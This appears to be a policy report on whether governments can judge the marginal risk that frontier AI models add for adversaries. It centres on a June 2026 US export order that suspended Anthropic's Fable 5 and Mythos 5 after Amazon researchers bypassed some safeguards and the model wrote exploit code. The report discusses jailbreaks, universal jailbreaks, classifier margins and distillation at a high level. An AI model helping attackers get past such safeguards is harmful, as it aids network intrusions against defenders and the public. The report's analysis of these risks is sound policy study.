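# Can governments judge whether a frontier AI model adds to what an adversary can already do?

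## What the determination asks and which agencies are involved

Before a government restricts exports of an AI model, it can ask whether the model would let a foreign hacking unit break into networks that the unit could not break into with the models, tools and experts it already has. The extra harm that the model makes possible is its incremental risk, which many writers call marginal risk. An incremental-risk determination is an official finding on whether a model materially expands what an adversary could do. The question comes up mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Some are closed models, which stay on the developer's computers and are available to customers over the internet. Others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

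Export controls require a company to get the state's permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers them for most items with both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 it applied them to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days after the order, Joseph Hoefer, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), distinguished two tests that a government might be using in such a case.

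Under the incremental-risk test, officials ask whether the model would let an adversary do materially more than it could with what is available elsewhere. If similar capability is already widespread, controlling one more model achieves little, so officials leave it alone. Under a capability-based trigger, officials ask only whether the model has a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is on the market. For example, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them would meet the capability-based trigger. Under the incremental-risk test, officials would still have to find out whether the adversary could get the same result from a model it already has.

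Hoefer expected the capability-based trigger to cover many more models, since nearly every frontier model can do something that an official could describe as sensitive. He also thought it would be far easier to administer. It requires only one measurement of one model, while the incremental-risk test also requires measuring everything the adversary might use instead and then making a forecast.

### The five steps

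An incremental-risk determination breaks down into five questions:

1. What can the model do on a harmful task once someone has removed or bypassed its safeguards?
2. What can the adversary already do without the model, using the best means it has? (This is the baseline.)
3. How large is the difference between the two on a real task?
4. How long will the difference last?
5. How much of the adversary's access to the model would a control deny?

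Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Testers assess what the model can do without them because a capable adversary will try to get past them. With an open-weight model this takes little effort, because the user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. With a closed model the adversary needs a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or staging requests that gets around the safeguards, and it may recover only part of what the model can do. In both cases the test result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, so a weak result may only mean that they did not try hard enough.

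The baseline differs from one adversary to another. A military intelligence service has trained staff, its own software and money to rent computers, while a lone criminal may have only a search engine and whatever open-weight model runs on a home machine. The same model can add almost nothing to what the service can do and a great deal to what the criminal can do, so governments have to make a separate determination for each kind of adversary.

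The comparison has to be about a real task because a model can know a great deal without helping anyone much. The standard example comes from biology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but that this information was also on the public internet. They cited two studies from that year in which access to a language model did not significantly improve on internet access for finding what a biological attack requires. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. Those studies tested models that are now more than two years old, so they are poor evidence about current ones. Still, two models can differ greatly on a test of what they know and only slightly on a test of what someone can do with them, or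 the reverse.

The duration of a model's advantage matters because the baseline changes as rival developers release new models. Officials can use the capability lag (the number of months by which one model trails another on a stated measure) to estimate how long a control has an advantage to protect. The advantage can also end when defenders repair the flaws that the model would have found.

Few controls deny an adversary all access to a model. The adversary may open accounts under false names, buy access through an intermediary in a third country or steal the model's parameters. A new control can deny almost no access to an open-weight model already on the internet, since nobody can recall the copies.

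Much of this follows the framework that Kapoor and colleagues built for open-weight models while the US government was preparing a report on them. They defined marginal risk as the additional risk that these models pose to society compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or another relevant reference point. Their framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the defences that exist without them; presents the evidence of marginal risk; considers how easily society could defend against the new risk; and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

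They applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not by itself show an increased risk. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models let people without skill produce pictures of specific victims and the available defences were weak. The judgement about software flaws describes early 2024 and rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. As of 2026, that assumption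 is disputed.

The six steps need changes before they can be applied to export control. Kapoor and colleagues were asking about open release, which is irreversible, so their framework has no separate step for how long a lead lasts or how much access a restriction denies. It gives defences two steps of their own, while the five questions above cover them in the third, because a test on a real task includes whatever the target does to protect itself, and again in the fourth. Kapoor and colleagues also state that their framework provides no way to weigh the harm a model adds against the good it does, a limit that any determination shares.

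### An invented example

The numbers that follow are made up. A foreign group attempts 20 intrusions a month. With a new American model 60% of its attempts succeed, and with the best alternative it already has 45% do. The lead over that alternative will last five months, and an export control would block 70% of the group's access to the model. The number of successful intrusions that the control prevents is then

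attempts per month × difference in success rate × months of lead × share of access blocked

which gives 20 × 0.15 × 5 × 0.7 = 10.5.

Suppose the testers overlooked a good open-weight model and the true baseline is 58%. The difference in success rate shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2, and the control prevents 20 × 0.02 × 5 × 0.7 = 1.4 intrusions. A capability-based trigger would give the same result in both cases, because the American model succeeds 60% of the time in each.

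An error in the baseline affects the result more than an error in anything else except the model's own success rate. The testers were wrong about the baseline by 13 points, or 29% of their estimate, and the benefit of the control fell by 87%. If they had instead been wrong about the length of the lead by 29%, so that it lasted about three and a half months, the control would still have prevented between seven and eight intrusions. The months, the attempts and the share of access are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same percentage. The baseline is subtracted from the model's success rate, so a small error matters more when the two are close, which is also when officials most need the answer.

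More testing helps only up to a point. If testers run 100 independent trials with the new model and 100 with the alternative, and observe success rates of 60% and 45%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 14 points, nearly as large as the difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 750 trials of each. More trials can't correct for a baseline that omits the adversary's best tool, or for testers who spend weeks trying to get the best performance from the new model and only an afternoon on the alternative.

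The example also assumes that the lead stays constant for five months and then disappears all at once. If the lead instead shrank steadily to nothing over that time, the control would prevent about half as many intrusions. The example also counts every success equally, whatever its harm. Preventing 1.4 mass-casualty attacks would justify a great deal of inconvenience, but preventing the theft of 10.5 mailboxes might not justify shutting foreign customers out of a product. Someone has to decide how large an expansion is "material", because the arithmetic can't determine that.

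### How US export controls handle the question

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the rules for dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers both. Its Commerce Control List describes items by their technical characteristics. A company must apply to BIS for a licence to export a listed item to a destination for which the rules require one. Giving a foreign national inside the United States access to controlled technology can also count as an export.

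Entries on the list work much like capability-based triggers. In December 2024, for example, BIS added machines that synthesise peptides, short protein chains that include some toxins. A machine is controlled if it is at least partly automated and can produce peptides at a scale of one millimole or more. An exporter can find this figure in the machine's specification without knowing anything about the rest of the market.

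BIS can also act on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter notifies the company of additional licence requirements for specific items going to specific recipients or destinations, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). BIS can send these letters quickly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022 ahead of its October rule on exports to China. Section 744.22(b) of BIS's rules, one of the provisions that allow such letters, requires officials to find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. They can make that finding without comparing the item with anything the intelligence service already has. The June 2026 letter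 to Anthropic relied on this provision and on section 1758 of ECRA, according to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

The incremental idea has a place in the law too, under the name of foreign availability. ECRA's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code, limits national security controls to items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to that country's advantage and America's harm. It adds that controls which the United States applies alone are generally less effective when the items are widely available from foreign sources. The detailed procedure stands in BIS's *Part 768*. Foreign availability exists when the Secretary of Commerce determines that an item meets four criteria:

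- a country can in fact obtain it, by making it or by buying it from a third country;
- the source is outside US jurisdiction;
- the quantity is enough to make the US control ineffective;
- the quality is comparable, in function, performance and any other attribute that was a reason for the control.

If all four hold, the Secretary lifts the national security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy ground for refusing a licence or the President keeps the control on national security grounds. If the President keeps the control, the President must also negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the supply.

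*Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, by two BIS division directors, Gonzalez and Koren, describes how this worked for plasma dry etching equipment, which cuts fine patterns into chips. In 2015 BIS staff visited a Chinese producer, then a chip factory that was using the Chinese tool. BIS found foreign availability and removed the national security control. In 2023 it added controls on newer, atomically precise equipment, which was available only from members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Gonzalez and Koren say the principle is to set control levels above foreign availability.

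An AI model fits this procedure badly. A factory visit can show that a machine exists and works, but it cannot show that one model matches another at breaking into networks. Quantity also means little for a file that anyone can copy. The timing is wrong too, because the procedure normally starts only after a control is in force. A company that wants the control lifted must gather evidence of a foreign equivalent, and the Secretary then has four months to decide. In the invented example, the entire lead lasted five months. Part 768 also dates from the 1990s, and its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

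Section 1758 deals with technologies too new for the list, and it comes closest to telling officials to do incremental-risk work in advance. It stands in the U.S. Code as section 4817 of title 50. It requires a continuing process among several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and it tells the participants to take three things into account:

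- the development of the technology in foreign countries;
- the effect that controls may have on its development in the United States;
- the effectiveness of controls in limiting its spread to foreign countries.

Foreign development is relevant to the baseline and to how long a lead will last, and effectiveness is relevant to how much access a control denies. The effect on American development lies outside the five questions, but considering it is part of the weighing of drawbacks that the framework of Kapoor and colleagues leaves out. Officials need only take these factors into account. The section sets no threshold for foreign development and does not forbid a control on a technology that others already have. The process must include a public comment period. The Secretary of Commerce may also use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, though the text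 provides for these as controls on technology that the process has identified.

BIS has rarely used section 1758 without allies. The page of its *Emerging Technology Division* lists 46 controls that followed agreement in an international group and one that the United States imposed alone. The unilateral control, from January 2020, covered AI software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery. The government asked the Wassenaar members to adopt it, did not get consensus, and let it expire in January 2023. The peptide machines are among the 46. Firms in Britain and Sweden were also making them, and Gonzalez and Koren concluded that working with partners was critical. An item available abroad can still be hard for an adversary to buy if the other supplier countries adopt the same control.

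### Who supplies which part of the answer

BIS decides whether to require a licence. One of its divisions identifies emerging technologies, and another assesses foreign capabilities, including what it calls "timelines to parity". CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, measures what models can do. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to Hoefer, it tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers, and has examined some with their safeguards removed. The intelligence agencies know most about the adversary's side of the comparison, namely which tools a foreign service has, which models it uses and what it is trying to do. The Energy Department's laboratories, which design the country's nuclear weapons, employ scientists who can judge whether a model's answer to a weapons question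 is correct and whether it goes beyond the open literature.

The Defense and State Departments also take part. Gonzalez and Koren list both, along with Energy, as core members of the committee that reviews candidate technologies under section 1758, and they call participation by the intelligence agencies "critical". None of these agencies has first-hand access to the developer's records of who uses the model and for what. Without those records, an estimate of how much access a control would deny is largely guesswork.

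Section 1758 does not state a role for CAISI. Congress passed it five years before the Commerce Department set up a body to test AI models. CAISI's measurements can still reach BIS, since both are part of the department. Hoefer found that no published standard specifies which test results should lead to which restrictions.

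## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Some accounts confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April. The law firm HSF Kramer, for example, calls the April model Mythos 5.

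Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming on June 9, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called officials that evening or the next morning.

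The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 was gone by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, pointed out that the US government had never before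 used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's lawyers reported on Mondaq. Anthropic could then restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce withdrew the whole order on June 30, 18 days after the first letter, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

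### Anthropic's claim that the capability was widely available

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. It said that the flaws found with the technique were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It called the capability in that report "widely available from other models" and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

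By June 30, Anthropic had run a fuller comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could each identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had. Anthropic tried eight models on the single exploit, and all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration.

Of these, Kimi K2.7 is the most important for the baseline, because a Chinese company made it and no American order can withdraw it. GPT-5.5 is an American closed model, so it would not count as foreign availability under BIS's rules, and Washington could try to restrict it as well.

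Anthropic ran the comparison in its own defence, and its post gives neither the number of attempts nor the success rates. The task was also too easy to rank the models, since all eight passed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better than the others Fable 5 would do on harder tasks if someone got further past its safeguards. It does support the narrower claim that this particular bypass gave an attacker nothing new.

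Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set them to block a good deal of harmless work too, leaving a margin around the tasks that would help an attacker. It said Amazon's researchers had reached that margin but not the tasks inside it. A more serious bypass would unlock one harmful behaviour, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch. It also said someone would probably find one eventually.

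Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In an interview reposted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, she said that other models could find the same bugs, often without a bypass if they lacked Fable 5's safeguards.

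She also signed an open letter that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised on Sunday, June 14. It went to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to SC Media. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by Tuesday. They objected mainly that the order took a good tool from the people who repair software while attackers kept tools almost as good. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, quotes them as writing that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that AI had been writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They listed GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi as able to do similar code reviews.

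The signatories' claim goes further than Anthropic's. On June 30 the company wrote that people could use Mythos 5 to find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". It defended Fable 5 by arguing that the safeguards kept those abilities out of reach. Anthropic and the signatories both wanted the order lifted, but they disagreed about whether the underlying model was ahead of its rivals, and on that question Anthropic was closer to the administration.

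### The government's case

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its national security apparatus was hardened enough. Tom's Hardware reported a concern that the two models' cyber capabilities would reach "people who shouldn’t have them".

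The official was also making a claim about the baseline. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5 with what other models can do, while the official compared the full capabilities of the underlying model with what other models can do. GPT-5.5's ability to find the same few bugs hardly matters to the official's comparison. The bypass worried officials because, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced them that jailbreaks giving users the model's more dangerous abilities were imminent.

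That forecast has some support. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a SiliconANGLE report that the red-team lead at UK AISI, four days before the order, spoke of "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The remark deserves some caution because it is third-hand and News Anyway is wrong about when Fable 5 returned. It is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no tester had yet succeeded.

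David Sacks gave the fullest account from the administration's side in a post on X on June 13. Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was previously the White House's lead AI adviser. By his account, a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government found the jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then issued the order reluctantly and hoped to lift it once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his description of the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, which it had always said should come first.

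Nolan relates that other officials gave Politico a similar account. They said that the order was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company and said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Much of this is compatible with Anthropic's version. Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Amodei thought the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawing it.

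The administration's position is stronger than its critics allowed, given what officials knew on the Friday. A model they believed to be the best in the world at breaking into computers had been on public sale for three days, and in that time a major cloud company had got past part of its safeguards. A pause of some days would have cost Anthropic money and annoyed its customers, while a successful attack on a power grid can't be undone. But a pause has to end at some point, and Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow bypass were enough to recall one, since every safeguard in the industry has such gaps.

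Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House imposed the export limits partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He attributed this to one person familiar with the matter, and could not establish how the White House had learned of it, which group it was or how the group had got in. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order, and that it prohibits use of its products from within China.

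If the report is true, the Chinese group did not need Amazon's bypass because it was using Mythos itself. Tests of what other models can do with the bugs in Amazon's report would then be irrelevant. The group could also have collected the model's answers in bulk and trained its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. But Albergotti does not distinguish Mythos 5 from the April model, so it is unclear which one the group is supposed to have used.

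Leaving the Chinese report aside, Anthropic and the administration could both have been right about the facts they stressed. Amazon's finding may have been commonplace even though the model was well ahead of its rivals. In that case, the argument for the order would have depended on how likely it was that someone would get from that finding to the model's more advanced capabilities before competing models caught up. Neither side published an estimate of that likelihood.

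### Interests and missing evidence

Nearly everyone who has described the evidence had something at stake. Anthropic was losing the use of its best product and was suing the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export order, but he had repeatedly clashed with the company himself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August, a California judge called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

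Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its warning went against an obvious interest. It is not known whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, but a source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. The signatories of the open letter defend networks for a living and wanted their tool back. Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic chose her, and that choice may have harmed the company. Kahn recounts that an unnamed source told Axios that the White House regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that bringing her in might have helped prompt the order.

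Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, contains little about the reasons for the order. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics of the national security concern, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it does not explain which uses by foreign military intelligence the two models would enable. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government, and accounts of its report come from Anthropic, Moussouris and officials. CAISI's findings would be the obvious independent check, but in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Reports of that instruction prompted the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on June 26 to Cairncross and the White House's director of science policy.

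### How far the government answered the five questions

Officials had less than a day between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, so any comparison with other models had to already exist or be finished in that time.

The government was best placed to answer the first question, what the model can do without its safeguards. Its testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. CAISI also seems to have tested the model itself some days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, according to Transformer. None of the results are public. Amazon's report covered only what one technique could get past the safeguards.

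All the public evidence on the baseline came from Anthropic's side of the dispute: its checks of June 12, its tests on eight models by June 30, and the opinions of Moussouris and the signatories. The administration offered one sentence from an unnamed official, who said in effect that no other model surpassed the bar. That may well have been correct, since Anthropic said much the same about Mythos 5. But a claim about the best model on the market does not establish what a particular adversary already has, and no official has publicly named the adversary or described its other means.

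Nobody published a measurement of the difference on a real task. Finding flaws in code is an early part of an attack. Mythos was notable because it could find several flaws and chain them together on its own, and Amazon's technique did not unlock that ability, as Kahn points out. To measure the difference, testers would have had to give one team Fable 5 with the bypass and another the best alternative, then compare how many defended systems each could break into.

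There was only passing mention of how long the lead would last. The signatories described Chinese open models as just months behind the best American ones, according to a Reuters report in Virginia Business. The official who spoke of first hardening the government's systems implied that the danger would pass once the defences were ready, but gave no date.

The last question is how much access a control would deny to the adversary. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world, and because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign, Americans lost the models too. An adversary using Fable 5 under a false name would also have lost access. But Anthropic already barred users in China, so among them the order newly cut off only those who were evading the bar, and no one has said how many there were. The order also cut off everyone else who used the models. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British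 member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. The order also applied to some of the engineers who might have repaired the safeguards. Rozenshtein raised this problem on June 15, and Lutnick's second letter addressed it only for Mythos 5.

Lutnick signed the order, and BIS issued it. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest among people close to the President: Sacks, Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick himself. Politico's list of officials in the discussions, which Transformer repeats, includes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, but no one from CAISI. Transformer describes CAISI as "only peripherally involved" and its evaluations as having had little influence on the outcome. Fall did hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but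 these took place on the Monday after the order.

CAISI therefore appears to have done part of the technical work in advance, but the decision-makers acted on a phone call from a company. They may also have had intelligence they could not disclose, as the report about a China-linked group suggests. On the public evidence, no agency determined the incremental risk before June 12.

### Why Commerce withdrew the order

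Most of the evidence suggests that Commerce withdrew the order because Anthropic had improved Fable 5's safeguards, rather than because officials had reassessed what other models can do. Sacks had said on June 13 that fixing the jailbreak would settle the matter. Working with the government, Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On June 30, Lutnick said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not mention other models. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

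Anthropic wrote that its new classifier blocks the specific technique in "over 99%" of cases. CyberScoop attributes a figure of "99.9%" to the company, but that number does not appear in Anthropic's post, so the lower one is safer to use. At 99%, one attempt in a hundred gets through, and at 99.9%, one in a thousand. If attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once at the first rate and about a 10% chance at the second. In practice, Anthropic monitors for repeated attempts, and it said that the few answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Neither figure measures how well the classifier would block techniques other than Amazon's.

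CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic, the only source for the verdict, says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that officials had treated as inadequate on June 12. A published report would show whether CAISI tested the model against a range of attacks or only against the one in Amazon's report.

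Some evidence suggests that the baseline comparison mattered. Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's findings with the government and Amazon, and compared the results with other models during that time. Officials may have found the comparison persuasive, but none has said so, and if they had simply accepted Anthropic's argument, the company would have had little reason to train a classifier against harmless behaviour.

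If Anthropic's comparison is right, the fix would barely hinder an attacker looking for the same vulnerabilities, because Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that could find them. It does inconvenience defenders, since Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The change makes more sense as a wider safety margin around the abilities that only the Mythos models have, which had worried the administration from the start.

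Neither explanation fits the second letter well. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, and Anthropic has not described any change to them. No one claimed that rival models had caught up with it in two weeks. Commerce changed who could use the model by allowing access for organisations that it trusted. Politics probably also helped to end the order. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

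After the withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. This is the incremental-risk test applied to a jailbreak instead of a whole model. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on this criterion. The other three are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could learn of it. The scale is a proposal by companies that sell AI models, and it would not bind Commerce.

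### The legal grounds and the lawsuit

Lutnick relied on ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) and on the military-intelligence rule in the EAR (section 744.22(b)). In a note on Mondaq, Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for several parts of the order.

They thought Commerce appeared to be treating an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time. The January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only a model's trained parameters. The legal definition of technology refers to information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter identified no such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

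The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had said the opposite about cloud software in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that were still on its website. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers saw the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power.

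The order also applied worldwide, although the reason for it concerned military intelligence in a short list of countries. The lawyers accepted that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they knew of no earlier case in which BIS had used that worry to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Commerce might defend the order, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, by arguing that a user who sends enough questions can train another model on the answers, so access could amount to releasing the technology bit by bit. The essay finds this a stretch, because the EAR do not treat it as an export when someone in the United States gives a foreigner a program's object code (the version a machine runs), even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, writing the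 day before the letter became public, thought the government had a plausible case because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained what someone needs to develop tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not refer to individual answers. Rozenshtein added that to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient, which was the fact in dispute.

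On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for drafting court documents, challenged the order in federal court in Washington. The company had built its product partly on Fable 5 and employs Canadians who work from Canada. In Legion LegalTech v. United States, it asked the court to set the order aside and to block its enforcement in the meantime. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that no existing export classification covers access to an AI model in the cloud. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it also argued that all frontier models can identify vulnerabilities, which would have put before a judge the question of what adversaries could already do with other models.

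Legion voluntarily dropped its claims days after the news that Commerce had withdrawn the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The suit ended without a judgment on whether BIS may control access to a model in this way or whether it must first consider what other models can do.

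## Reviews of new models since June 2026

On June 2, ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets out a milder procedure for new models, in which developers can choose to let the government examine a model before they release it. Trump had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The signed order gives officials 30 days of early access. Earlier drafts gave them 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

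### What the order provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until August 1 to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same date, they also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. They were to consult several White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

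The order does not otherwise define a covered model, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and Pentagon officials. Commerce is not on that list. The wording does not make it entirely clear whether the director determines only the threshold or also rules on each model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both.

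Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which it selects together with the government. The public may have to wait longer than these partners, although several news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order has no provision for what happens if officials dislike what they find, and it doesn't empower them to refuse a release or require them to report their findings.

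The order requires officials to measure a new model against a threshold, but not to compare it with models already available at home or abroad. It therefore works as a capability-based trigger, though meeting the threshold leads to a request for access instead of a ban. The order covers only cyber capabilities, not biology or other routes to mass harm.

The NSA could still make the comparison. The benchmarking process applies to "AI models" in general, so its staff could run the same tests on Chinese models and set the threshold just above the best of them. Covered models would then exceed the baseline, at least on the day the staff set the threshold. But if a new Chinese open-weight model passed that threshold in November, an American model released in December with a slightly higher score would still be covered, even though adversaries could download something nearly as good. The NSA would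 have to keep moving the threshold to prevent this. The order requires agencies to "maintain" the benchmarking process but sets no schedule for revising the threshold.

The rest of the order helps explain why its drafters did not need a comparison. Section 2 directs agencies to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. The early access therefore gives defenders a head start, which can be worth a month's delay even if an adversary will soon have an equally good model.

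### GPT-5.6

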